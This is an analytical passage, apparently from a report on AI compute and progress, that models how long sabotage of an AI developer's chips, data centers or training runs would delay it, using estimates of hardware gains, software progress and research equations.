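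The threefold speedup also took time to achieve. Nvidia had raised performance per Blackwell chip by 42 percent since the previous round of the benchmark, through the 4-bit format and other software changes. Without those changes, Blackwell would have been about 2.1 times as fast as Hopper, and the delay would have been 6.9 months. A developer that replaces its chips as soon as a new generation comes out may therefore get a much smaller speedup than the one measured in later benchmarks.

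Some chip upgrades bring smaller gains. Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* lists the GB300, an improved Blackwell chip, as up to 1.6 times as fast at training as the GB200. Nvidia's published MLPerf results for Rubin cover only inference (running a finished model), where it achieved up to 3.7 times the GB300's throughput. Training places different demands on a chip, so that number doesn't belong in the restart formula.

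### If construction slows down

In 2025, Epoch AI argued that growth in computing capacity would slow as projects became larger. Investors prefer to see what each stage of expansion earns before paying for the next, and each stage takes longer than the last. A developer can buy GPUs in about half a year, but a large data center takes one to two years and a new chip factory four to five. Epoch AI's best guess was that every tenfold increase in computing capacity adds about a year between planning and use. That would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030, on the existing trend, to around 2035.

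xAI built Colossus 1 in 122 days, much faster than usual, but Epoch AI still expected a slowdown, though possibly a milder one. There is no sign of it yet in the leading developers' spending. Epoch AI's projection assumed that OpenAI's stock of compute would grow 2.2x a year, but OpenAI's spending on compute has lately grown 3x a year and Anthropic's 4x. Growth in worldwide chip sales may have slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant, and Epoch AI thinks it could be a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips arrive.

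Even if construction stays fast, the leading developers' capacity can keep growing faster than the world's only while other users hold a large share of the chips. In Epoch AI's example, two developers together start with a fifth of the world's capacity and quadruple it each year while the world total triples. Within five years they would have about 80 percent of the total. After that, their capacity could grow little faster than chip production.

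Slower growth in computing capacity would slow a developer's recovery from an attack on its chips. Suppose a developer loses half its chips but still receives new ones as planned. If its capacity had been growing fourfold a year, it would regain its old capacity in 3.5 months. With twofold growth, it would take seven months. In both cases, it would then still have a third less capacity than it would have had without the attack, because the new chips would have arrived anyway.

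Longer construction times matter even more if the attack destroys the building. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the time to build a gigawatt-scale data center at about two years. A developer that lost a four-month run on its last day and then waited 25 months for a new site would have a nominal downtime of 29 months. If chips improved by 49 percent a year and the developer spent the same amount on them, the second run would take about a month and a half, so newer chips would recover only two and a half of the 29 months.

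The developer could avoid most of that wait by moving to another site, but the largest data centers have few substitutes. Colossus 2, the largest known, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and in mid-2026 Epoch AI expected no larger site before October 2027. Epoch also projected that Meta's Prometheus and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene would each reach about a million by November 2026, but both serve the developer's competitors.

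## What better algorithms and data contribute to a restart

A developer whose chips survive an attack gains nothing from newer hardware, so the time it recovers depends on software progress. In a 2026 review, Epoch AI found published estimates of this progress ranging from about 1.1× to 300× a year for pretraining alone.

The delay is less uncertain than the rate of software improvement. Suppose again that an attacker destroys a four-month run on its last day and the developer then sits idle for two months. The restart formula gives an effective delay of 4.8 months if software improves 2× a year and 2.6 months if it improves 50×, so a 25-fold disagreement about the rate changes the estimated delay by a little over two months.

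### How researchers measure software progress

To measure software progress, a researcher needs each model's training compute, release date and capability. Developers often keep the compute secret, and few benchmarks stay useful for long because the best models soon score close to the maximum.

The simpler method is to pick a test score, find each model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model had, and fit a line to their compute over time. Each line is fitted to very few models. Epoch AI's database has compute estimates for many models released between March 2023 and September 2025, and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index scores them by their average on ten benchmarks. In these data, the line for an index score of 50 has only two models, released five weeks apart, and implies that the compute needed to reach that score falls by a factor of 2.1 a year. The line for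 a score of 45 has six models and implies a factor of about 30,000 a year.

The median across all score levels is 16× a year, and a weighted average is just under 60×. The median is more trustworthy because one extreme estimate can't move it much. If we leave out Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which probably used an unusual amount of compute for their ability, the median stays at 16× while the weighted average drops to 44×.

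The other method is to fit a statistical model that relates compute, date and capability. This uses more of the data, but the result depends on the assumed relationship. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) applied this method to language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pretraining compute needed for a given result fell by a factor of about 3 each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated a factor of about 6.

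Statistical models of this kind may assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. If the later AI models in a dataset come from more skilled developers, the difference in skill looks like progress. Epoch AI cites Parker Whitfill's objection that the true growth rate could be as low as one ninth of one such estimate.

The review gives its author's personal best guess of 10× a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2× to 50×. This estimate covers all training, including the reinforcement learning that most earlier estimates left out or captured only partly. Comparing OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3 implies a lower rate of 2× to 5× a year, because gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

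In the six-month case, the effective delay is 4.3 months at an improvement rate of 3× a year, 3.6 at 6×, 3.3 at 10×, 3.0 at 16× and 2.5 at 60×. The highest of these rates come from tracking scores that some developer had already reached, and a sabotaged developer may be trying to reach a score that no one has reached yet.

### Leaders and followers

Once one developer has a capable model, others can save a great deal of compute through distillation, which means training on that model's outputs. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. Comparing the two models gives a gain of more than thirtyfold, but that figure excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

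Followers also know from the leader's example that the capability is possible, and they may know roughly how the leader achieved it, so they can avoid some dead ends.

A leader that loses a unique run has no better model to learn from. Its older models can write training data for the second run, but they could have done the same for the first. If the lost run was almost finished, the leader knows that its recipe works, which removes some risk, but repeating the recipe takes the same compute. Frontier progress is therefore the better guide to how much time a leader recovers.

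A leader may, however, have another model nearly as good as the one it lost. In August 2026, Anthropic had an unreleased model that predicted text almost as well as Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest released model. If an attacker had destroyed every copy of Fable 5.2, Anthropic could have used the unreleased model to generate training data for a replacement, which would have put it in a position closer to a follower's.

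A follower can expect something closer to catch-up progress, though probably less than the measured rates. Developers increasingly train models for the kinds of questions found in benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data, so newer models' scores can overstate their general ability. Many newer models also reason at length before they answer, which raises their scores without much extra training compute but makes them more expensive to run. A follower that needs cheap and broadly capable models may save less than the scores suggest.

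Distillation is one of several ways in which data, rather than algorithms, reduce the compute a developer needs. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the two effects separately. They took a published training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on different combinations of recipe and dataset, using up to 10^19 operations. Better data cut the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better models and training techniques cut it by a factor of 3.7.

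If the two factors multiply, the total is 44× over six years, or about 1.9× a year. That is lower than most other estimates, but Patel and Han tested only small models, public methods and pretraining. Leading developers also spend billions of dollars on private data.

Good data are easy to copy, so a developer would still have them after most attacks on a training run. An attack that made the developer distrust its data would be more serious. If the developer had to go back to an older dataset it still trusted, it would lose some of the gains from better data, the largest source of progress, and the second run could take longer than the first.

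Some developers also have much better methods than others. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes how a company without a large cluster matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, one of the leading open-weight pretrained models, with about 50 times less compute. The run cost about half a million dollars.

Obtaining a recipe like that would give a trailing developer a one-time jump in efficiency rather than a higher yearly rate of improvement. Suppose the developer lost its four-month run, was idle for two months and in that time obtained methods ten times as efficient as its own. Its second run would take 0.4 months, making the effective delay 2.4 months. With average progress of 10× a year instead, the delay would have been 3.3 months.

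### Gains that depend on the size of the run

Some methods help large runs more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) compared Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, with LSTMs, an older design they replaced. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM with 10^15 training operations and 26 times as efficient with 3×10^16. This fourfold increase in its advantage came from using 30 times the compute, without any new invention.

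The advantage of newer algorithms over LSTMs grows with the size of the training run, which makes software progress harder to measure because developers have kept increasing the size of their runs. If the advantage keeps growing at the same pace, the total gain over LSTMs is more than 20,000× at 10^23 operations. That works out to 2.23× a year, although researchers made few large discoveries in that period. Most of the gain comes from two changes: the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

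This is a long extrapolation, since the largest experiments used 10^18 operations and those on LSTMs used fewer than 10^17. But if the pattern holds, the usual estimates overstate how much a restarted run would gain. A developer that loses a run today already had the benefit of Transformers and a good balance of data at that scale. Repeating a run of the same size gains only from methods developed since the first one began.

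Davidson (2026) thinks the resulting error is small, because AI companies probably measure their progress from one model to the next rather than over a decade (*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3×10^25 in 2026. Its old methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the second model, so the company records a gain of a little over 3×. With only 10^25 operations, the new methods would have given a gain of 2.5×.

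A developer that restarts needs even less than that, because it only has to match the first model. If the advantage of the new methods changes steadily with scale, the developer could match that model with slightly less than half the compute by Davidson's numbers, a gain of about 2.1×. In the six-month case, a yearly rate of 2.1× gives an effective delay of 4.8 months, while the rate the company recorded gives 4.2. The 0.6-month error is small for an argument about the long-term pace of AI, but it is about a third of the 1.8 months the developer seemed to win back.

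It is unclear how much recent progress has depended on larger runs. Davidson (2026) says in *Updates from METR report* that algorithms might improve much more slowly if training runs couldn't grow. An attack that kept a developer's chip fleet small could slow its algorithmic progress by limiting the size of its runs and by taking away computing power for experiments.

There is also evidence that progress can be fast without larger training runs. Epoch AI notes that capabilities kept improving over the previous year although training compute grew little, and thinks better data are the more likely explanation. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that it had trained most of its Claude models released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, in many cases far fewer. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the company clarified that this count includes reinforcement learning.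 A reply there points out that the very best models may have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" models.

Runs of this size are also easier to repeat. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and a large run might achieve 40 percent of that. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take about 24,000 H100s four months, and that many chips is less than a tenth of the capacity of Colossus 1. A developer that lost the cluster it was using for such a run could probably move the work to another part of its fleet. Better software can therefore shorten the wait before the second run as well as the run itself.

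### Faster progress in 2026

All the estimates so far rest mainly on models released before 2026, and progress at the leading developers appears to have sped up since. The most striking evidence comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published how well the company's pretrained models predict text.

The measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. Researchers calculate it by taking the negative logarithm of the probability a model assigned to each word fragment that actually came next, then averaging the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A lower score is better. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reached 0.761, and an unreleased model reached 0.732.

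Cotra and Denain date the sevenfold acceleration in these data to February 2026, though the true factor could be anywhere from about 4 to 10. Multiplying the growth rate *g* by seven would be a mistake, because it would turn 3× a year into more than 2,000×, and no other evidence supports growth that fast.

OpenAI's chart plots loss against date, not training compute, so some of the improvement may come from larger runs. For this reason, Raschka would like to see the same data plotted against compute. OpenAI also measured loss on a fairly small sample of its own code, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that the company may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into fragments. He doubts, though, that the acceleration is an artifact of the measurement.

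The sudden drop may also reflect a backlog of research. The chart is nearly flat for almost three years, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied the research accumulated in that time all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms.

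A restart recovers much more time when there is a backlog of improvements that are ready but that the lost run didn't use. If an attacker had destroyed an OpenAI run just before these improvements were ready, the second run could have used all of them and finished much sooner. A few months later, new runs already included them, so a restart would have gained much less. A yearly average can't show how large the backlog is at a given moment.

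Anthropic's record shows a smaller change. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's post about pacing AI development, lists the losses of successive Claude models. Anthropic and OpenAI measured losses on different text, so their values are not comparable, but the pace of change is still informative.

| Period | Fall in Anthropic's loss | Yearly pace |
|---|---|---|
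| Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (March 2023 to February 2025) | 0.313 to 0.279 | 0.018 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview (February 2025 to April 2026) | 0.279 to 0.250 | 0.025 |
| Mythos Preview to the best unreleased model (April to November 2026) | 0.250 to 0.225 | 0.043 |

The pace rose by about 40 percent from the first period to the second, and by about 70 percent from the second to the third. The second figure is based on one public release date and one internal one, which exaggerates the pace if Anthropic finished Mythos Preview well before releasing it. Either way, the pace changed far less than at OpenAI.

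Loss also misses much of what makes models more capable. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a much better loss, 0.876, but scores 137, lower than o1. Judged by this index, a developer that lost a run like GPT-4.5's could have done better by applying reinforcement learning to a weaker pretrained model than by repeating the run.

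In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models with equally good pretraining and found that capability still rose 52 percent as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with an interval of 35 to 75 percent. Estimates based on pretraining alone, including the historical 3× a year, are therefore probably too low for a developer that can also improve its reinforcement learning.

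Progress on capability indexes has not sped up nearly as much as improvement in the loss of OpenAI's models. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR, a group that evaluates AI models, hypothesizes that the gap may arise because models differ in how well they use longer answers.

The best evidence on capability at a single developer is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the main result, which is that Anthropic's capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI systems doing AI research probably caused most of the speedup. Outsiders can't check this well because Anthropic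 redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Doubling *g* squares the yearly factor, so if software progress had been 3× a year, it would now be 9×, and the effective delay in the six-month case would fall from 4.3 to 3.3 months. At the ends of METR's interval, the delay would be 4.0 or 2.8 months. This assumes that software progress sped up in proportion to capability. The calculation would be wrong if some of the acceleration came from more computing power.

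Anthropic may also have sped up partly because it was catching up with OpenAI, which would make its acceleration less useful as a guide to frontier progress. The blogger nostalgebraist (2024) argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread still active in late 2026, that each company sped up once, by about a factor of two. OpenAI did so in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic in late 2025. Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI.

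Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also links faster progress to the arrival of reasoning models. One of its four measures showed no acceleration. It comes from a test in which models get only five attempts to write working code and can't use other tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. A developer trying to regain that kind of capability should expect slower progress.

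### Which rate to use

The right estimate depends on the sabotaged developer. The ranges in this table are judgments based on the evidence above, and the delays are for the six-month case.

| Developer | Software progress per year | Effective delay |
|---|---|---|
| A leader that lost a unique run | 3× to 10× | 4.3 to 3.3 months |
| A follower that can learn from a stronger model | 10× to 20× | 3.3 to 2.9 months |
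| A leader whose methods leaked or that published them | 3× to 10×, then 10× to 20× once another developer reaches the capability | 4.3 to 2.9 months |

For a leader, 3× is a cautious lower value because it is based on pretraining before 2024 and omits most gains from reinforcement learning. But the rate could be lower if new methods help only in larger runs. The upper value is Epoch AI's best guess for overall software progress. It is also close to what 3× would become if the growth rate had doubled, as capability growth did at Anthropic.

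A follower's range runs from that best guess to slightly above the median of 16× for catch-up progress. The average is higher, at nearly 60×, but it depends too much on a few unusual lines. The leader's range is safer to use if the stronger model is unavailable or its owner prevents others from training on its outputs.

A leak doesn't directly help the sabotaged developer, because it already had the methods. The developer benefits only if others publish improvements to them or use them to train a model it can learn from, which takes time. In the six-month case, another developer would speed up the restart only if it reached the lost capability within about two months of the attack. After an 18-month outage, others may well have reached it, but the delay would be about 18.5 months with progress of 3× a year and 18.0 months at 20×, a difference of only about two weeks.

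## When lost compute slows research itself

The restart formula assumes that a developer's methods keep improving while it can't train. Improving them takes chips, because researchers find better methods mostly by training models in different ways and comparing the results. If an attack destroys those chips too, the developer may have to restart with old methods.

In the six-month case, suppose all research stops during the two idle months. The second run then gains only from the four months of progress before the attack. If progress is 3× a year, that run takes 2.8 months instead of 2.3, and the effective delay rises from 4.3 to 4.8 months. At 10×, the delay rises from 3.3 to 3.9 months. If the developer is idle for 18 months instead of two, the delay rises from 18.5 to 20.8 months at 3× and from 18.1 to 19.9 at 10×.

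These delays are still shorter than the nominal downtimes of 6 and 22 months. To delay the developer by more than the downtime, an attack has to leave it short of chips even after it resumes training.

### How developers divide their compute

Only a small part of the compute that developers buy for research and development (R&D) goes to final training runs. Denain and Wu put the share at 9.6 percent for OpenAI in 2024. For two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, they found 12.3 and 22.6 percent over one-year periods ending in 2025. MiniMax's share is higher partly because of its video models. Without them, the share would be about 12 percent.

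OpenAI's share is a rough estimate based on documents the company showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. They listed $1 billion of research compute, but OpenAI was spreading that cost over several years, so Epoch AI assumed the true amount for 2024 was $2 billion. Adding $3 billion of training compute gives a total of $5 billion, of which final runs took about $500 million.

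Final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, while engineers fix bugs or prepare the next test. Some of the remaining money pays for things other than experiments, such as synthetic data.

The share of OpenAI's R&D compute that goes to final training runs may have fallen since. Epoch AI reports that the company expected to spend about $9 billion on R&D compute in 2025, while GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's.

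A developer that loses only the chips it was using for a final run keeps most of its research capacity, but it has to divert some of that capacity to repeat the run. If a four-month run uses a tenth of a year's R&D compute, it occupies 30 percent of the developer's R&D capacity while it lasts. After losing those chips, the developer would have to take 43 percent of its remaining chips from other work to repeat the run at the original speed.

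### How much compute new methods need

Past discoveries needed surprisingly little compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pretraining innovations that went into Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he estimated from the original publication how many operations the experiments took and how fast the hardware was. Developing the Transformer, for example, took about 4×10^19 operations on a single machine with eight GPUs.

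Barnett then asked how many of these innovations researchers could have developed under a strict compute limit. About half needed no more operations than training GPT-2, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100s. Nine of the 36 took almost no operations because they only made existing calculations run more efficiently, though some still required a large cluster for testing. He concluded that limits on compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

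However, the requirements are growing. Among innovations that took more than a negligible number of operations, the number required rose 2.53-fold a year (95 percent interval 1.86 to 3.38). If the trends continue to 2028, a typical innovation will take about 10^24 operations and 1,000 H100s, which would run for about a month at 40 percent of peak speed. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, so a developer of that size could lose nearly all its chips and still run such an experiment.

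It couldn't run many of them, though, and Barnett's figures leave out most of the experiments that developers do. They cover the published work behind ideas that succeeded, but not the failed ideas, the early exploration or the later tests on larger models. They also exclude reinforcement learning and anything discovered by closed developers such as OpenAI. Barnett also notes a bias in the opposite direction, since researchers with little compute would use it more carefully and look for ideas that take less of it to test.

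Small experiments can also mislead researchers, because some methods that help large runs do little for small models or make them worse. One of Davidson's made-up examples is a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the model for each word fragment. It cuts compute by 10 percent in a small run but is four times as efficient in a large one. A developer left with a small cluster might test such a method and reject it. Other gains do appear at small scale. Epoch AI combined three well-known improvements in a small model and found that they made training about 3.5 times as efficient.

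Given Barnett's evidence, research is unlikely to stop completely as long as some chips survive. How much it slows depends on the value of running many experiments instead of a few.

### The research equation

Economists often model innovation as a process in which effort produces ideas and ideas gradually get harder to find. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, applied this approach to AI with the equation

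dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ.

*A* is the efficiency of the developer's algorithms, measured as the effective compute it gets from each training operation. *E* is its experiment compute and *t* is time in years, so dA/dt is how fast its algorithms improve. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to".

The exponent λ determines how much extra experiments help. If λ is 0.45, doubling experiment compute makes algorithms improve 1.37 times as fast. The exponent β determines how much harder progress becomes as *A* grows. Each doubling of *A* divides the yearly percentage gain from the same experiments by 2^β.

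If experiment compute grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of *A* settles at λ/β times that rate. The extra experiments then offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. If compute grows half as fast, software progress eventually slows by half.

Whitfill and colleagues used this relationship to forecast time horizons, a measure of AI capability developed by METR. A model with a 50 percent horizon of one month succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person about a month. From 2019 to 2025, the 50 percent horizon doubled every seven months, while OpenAI's R&D compute grew at a roughly constant rate.

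In the model, the horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by *A*. If training and experiment compute grow together, and the horizon rises by a fixed percentage for each 1 percent increase in effective compute, then the horizon's growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of R&D compute, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of the horizon.

To test the second condition, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in each family used the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose with compute in nearly a straight line, with about the same slope in both families. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark, and 95 percent after they corrected for models with an inefficient balance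 of size and training data. They estimate that ten times as much training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long.

This gives the model only limited support, because the test covers just two families, most of the horizons are inferred from other benchmarks, and the line flattens somewhat for the largest models. The test also provides no evidence about λ or β, since the algorithms in each family don't change.

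Whitfill and colleagues then combined the model with OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, under which growth slows from about 2028. They forecast that AI would reach a one-month horizon at 50 percent reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute kept growing as before. At 80 percent reliability, the delay would be seven years, because more of the progress has to happen after growth slows. Both delays would be longer if the flattening among large models is real.

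The forecast is about a slowdown in spending, but an attack that permanently slowed the growth of a developer's compute would have the same effect. A short interruption would not, because growth could return to its earlier rate.

### Whether AI labor can replace chips

The equation has no term for human or AI labor. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster without additional chips. When they include human researchers, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by 45 percent instead of 50.

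Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, think such runaway progress is plausible. They argue that once AI can do all AI research, it could produce dramatically better systems within months on a fixed stock of chips. They accept that a shortage of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, but say that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments each year. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) likewise concludes that there is a good chance the shortage would not prevent an explosion.

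AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected the need for experiments to keep limiting progress even with abundant AI labor. But they thought AI could get much more out of each experiment, for instance by catching subtle bugs and stopping unpromising tests early. Their guesses for the overall pace of AI progress ranged from 2 to 20 times today's.

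Recent evidence from Anthropic suggests that both labor and compute matter. METR attributed 80 percent of the acceleration in the company's R&D to AI. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) puts AI's share below half. He argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments, and that the extra compute deserves part of the credit.

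Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45. In this model, labor achieves nothing without compute, but progress continues at 73 percent of its usual speed with half the usual compute. The model seems more realistic than either extreme, and 0.45 is a reasonable value for λ, although it is an assumption. A poll of AI researchers suggested that ten times the experiment compute multiplies research effort by about 2.5, which implies a λ of 0.40.

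### If the compute comes back

Suppose an attack stops all of a developer's experiments for six months, after which its experiment compute returns to the level it would have reached without the attack. The research equation then implies that the developer gradually makes up most of the lost time. The calculation below is this reference's own.

The equation makes *A*^β proportional to all the research effort the developer has made so far, where the effort at each moment is *E*^λ. If compute grows exponentially, effort does too, at a rate *r* equal to λ times the growth rate of compute. A stop of length *s* removes a fixed amount of effort. As later effort accumulates, that amount becomes a smaller and smaller part of the total. At a time τ after research restarts, software is behind by

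delay = −ln(1 − (1 − exp(−*rs*))·exp(−*r*τ))/*r*.

The exponent β cancels out, so the result doesn't depend on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

If λ is 0.45, *r* is 0.62 a year for Anthropic, where compute spending grows fourfold a year, and 0.49 a year for OpenAI, where it grows threefold. The main case below uses 0.55.

| Growth of research effort | Delay when research restarts | One year later | Two years later |
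|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 a year (compute only doubles each year) | 6 months | 4.3 months | 3.1 months |
| 0.55 a year (main case) | 6 months | 3.3 months | 1.8 months |
| 0.81 a year (main case, with staff also growing 1.6× a year) | 6 months | 2.4 months | 1.0 month |

In the main case, the missing six months would have supplied 24 percent of all research effort by the time research restarts. That share falls to 14 percent one year after the restart and 8 percent after two years. The third row adds labor, using the rate at which OpenAI's staff has grown.

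These are delays in software, and the delay in capability can be shorter. If the developer's training runs have also returned to their planned size, only its algorithms are behind. A 3.3-month software delay then delays capability by only about 1.7 months, assuming training compute and software grow equally fast.

A complete stop is also an extreme case. Researchers without chips can still write code and plan experiments, so they would have many ideas ready to test when the chips came back. If half of the experiment compute stayed available during the six months, software would end up only about 1.5 months behind. The developer that moved 43 percent of its remaining chips to a second training run would do research at 78 percent of the usual speed during that run, which is a small loss if the run is short.

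This assumes that the developer's compute catches up with its old trend. Suppose the attack also interrupts construction and deliveries, so that the developer resumes after six months with the same chips as before and its compute continues to grow from there. Everything then happens six months late, and the delay never shrinks.

### If the compute stays low

An attack may also leave a developer with much less compute for years. If its compute falls to a tenth but still quadruples every year, the developer always has the compute it would otherwise have had 20 months earlier. By the same equation, its delay approaches 20 months. If it lost half its compute, the delay would approach six months.

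The delay can become much longer if the compute also stops growing. According to a 2026 estimate, a company whose compute fell tenfold and stayed there, with equal cuts to experiments, AI research agents and final training runs, would progress about six times more slowly (80 percent interval 3.5 to 8) than a company whose compute and labor also stopped growing but whose compute was not cut. If the company without the cut needed a year to get from one level of capability to the next, the one with a tenth of the compute would need about six years, a delay of five years. It would fall even further behind a company whose compute kept growing.

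The estimate comes from the forecasting model described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), with one important change to how it calculates effective compute. A better algorithm only helps with training that the developer has yet to do. Many models, however, multiply all past training compute by the efficiency of today's algorithms, as if the old training had used them too.

Suppose a developer has used 10 units of compute to train a model, and then its algorithms become three times as efficient. Under the usual formula, it would now have 30 units of effective compute, but its model is no better than before. To bring the model to 30, it has to add 20 units of effective compute, which takes 6.7 units of real compute with the new algorithms. That takes eight months if the developer can use 10 units a year, and 6.7 years if its compute is cut tenfold, to 1 unit a year.

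The slowdown is less than tenfold because research loses less than training does. If *k* is the cut in compute and ρ is the factor by which research effort falls, the slowdown *N* is

*N* = (ρ·*k*^β)^(1/(1+β)).

The formula follows from comparing two developers at the same level of capability, one with the compute cut and one without. The developer with the cut took longer to reach that level, so its algorithms had more time to improve and are σ times better. Its training hardware is *k* times slower, so its models improve *k*/σ times more slowly. Its research effort is ρ times smaller and its next improvements are harder to find, so its algorithms improve ρ·σ^β times more slowly. In the long run the two slowdowns must be equal, and setting both to *N* and eliminating σ gives the formula.

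It also gives sensible results at the extremes. If ideas get harder to find very quickly, β is large and *N* approaches *k*, the full tenfold cut, so software offers almost no help. If ideas barely get harder to find, β is close to zero and *N* approaches ρ, so only the loss of research effort matters.

With a tenfold cut and the poll's figure of 2.5 for ρ, *N* is 5 if β is 1 and 6 if β is about 1.7, meaning that the slower developer's algorithms are 1.7 times as good at the same capability. The median estimate is consistent with the formula, but it depends on a parameter that nobody has measured well. It also assumes that research responds to a tenfold cut in the same proportion as to a small one, which is a long extrapolation.

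The sixfold estimate may be too low for a sabotaged developer. It treats AI development as one continuous training run, in which the company keeps its best model and can always improve it. A developer that had lost its chips and its model would have to rebuild the model with a tenth of the compute before it could make new progress.

The slowdown is closer to fivefold if the cut comes two years before AI can fully automate coding, because human researchers still do more of the work then. Merely stopping compute growth could also cause a long delay if done early enough. With one developer's settings, the AI Futures Model predicts full automation of coding in 2030 if compute keeps growing. If growth stopped at the start of 2027, the date would move to 2039. If it stopped at the start of 2029, the date would move only to March 2031, because most of the necessary compute would already be in place.

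### When the lost model would have done research

Sabotage can slow research even if every chip survives, because developers now use their own models to do research. If an attacker destroys a new model, the developer also can't use it to help develop the next one.

Suppose the model would have made research *m* times as fast, and sabotage delays it by a time *d*. In the meantime, the developer continues at its old speed. The model would have done that work in *d*/*m*, so any later target slips by

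*d* − *d*/*m* = *d*(1 − 1/*m*).

If the model would have doubled the speed of research, a later target slips by half of *d*. In the six-month case with software progress of 3× a year, the developer gets the model 4.3 months late and reaches the later target 2.2 months late. If the model would have made research 20 times as fast, the later target slips by 4.1 months. The slip can't exceed *d* as long as research continues at the old speed or better. It also doesn't grow after the model arrives, because the developer then has the same tools it would have had without the attack.

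The value of *m* is probably well below 2 for a single model today. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has probably passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research. But that acceleration is the combined effect of several generations of models, and a developer that loses its newest model can still use the others. If the newest model would have raised the pace from 1.6 to 2 times that earlier pace, *m* is 1.25, and a 4.3-month delay postpones the later target by less than a month.

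A shortage of experiment compute lowers *m* further. In the model Tadepalli uses, a system that doubles research labor makes progress only 1.46 times as fast if compute stays the same, so losing the system for a time *d* delays a later target by about a third of *d*. To double the pace without more chips, the system would have to multiply research labor by 3.5.

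## Whether the delay lasts, and what other projects do to it

The estimates so far are for the delay in reaching one specific capability, usually the one that the lost run was meant to reach. A developer that reaches it 4.3 months late may also be 4.3 months late in reaching the next one, or it may be back on schedule by then. If the attacker wants to slow a country with several strong developers, delaying one of them may hardly matter.

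### Two models of recovery

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple models of what happens when a leading developer stops doing larger training runs for a while and then resumes. If progress resumes at its old rate, a six-month stop leaves the developer six months behind permanently. If the developer catches up to an underlying path of progress once it can train again, the delay disappears. The post suggests that the truth is somewhere between the two but leaves open where.

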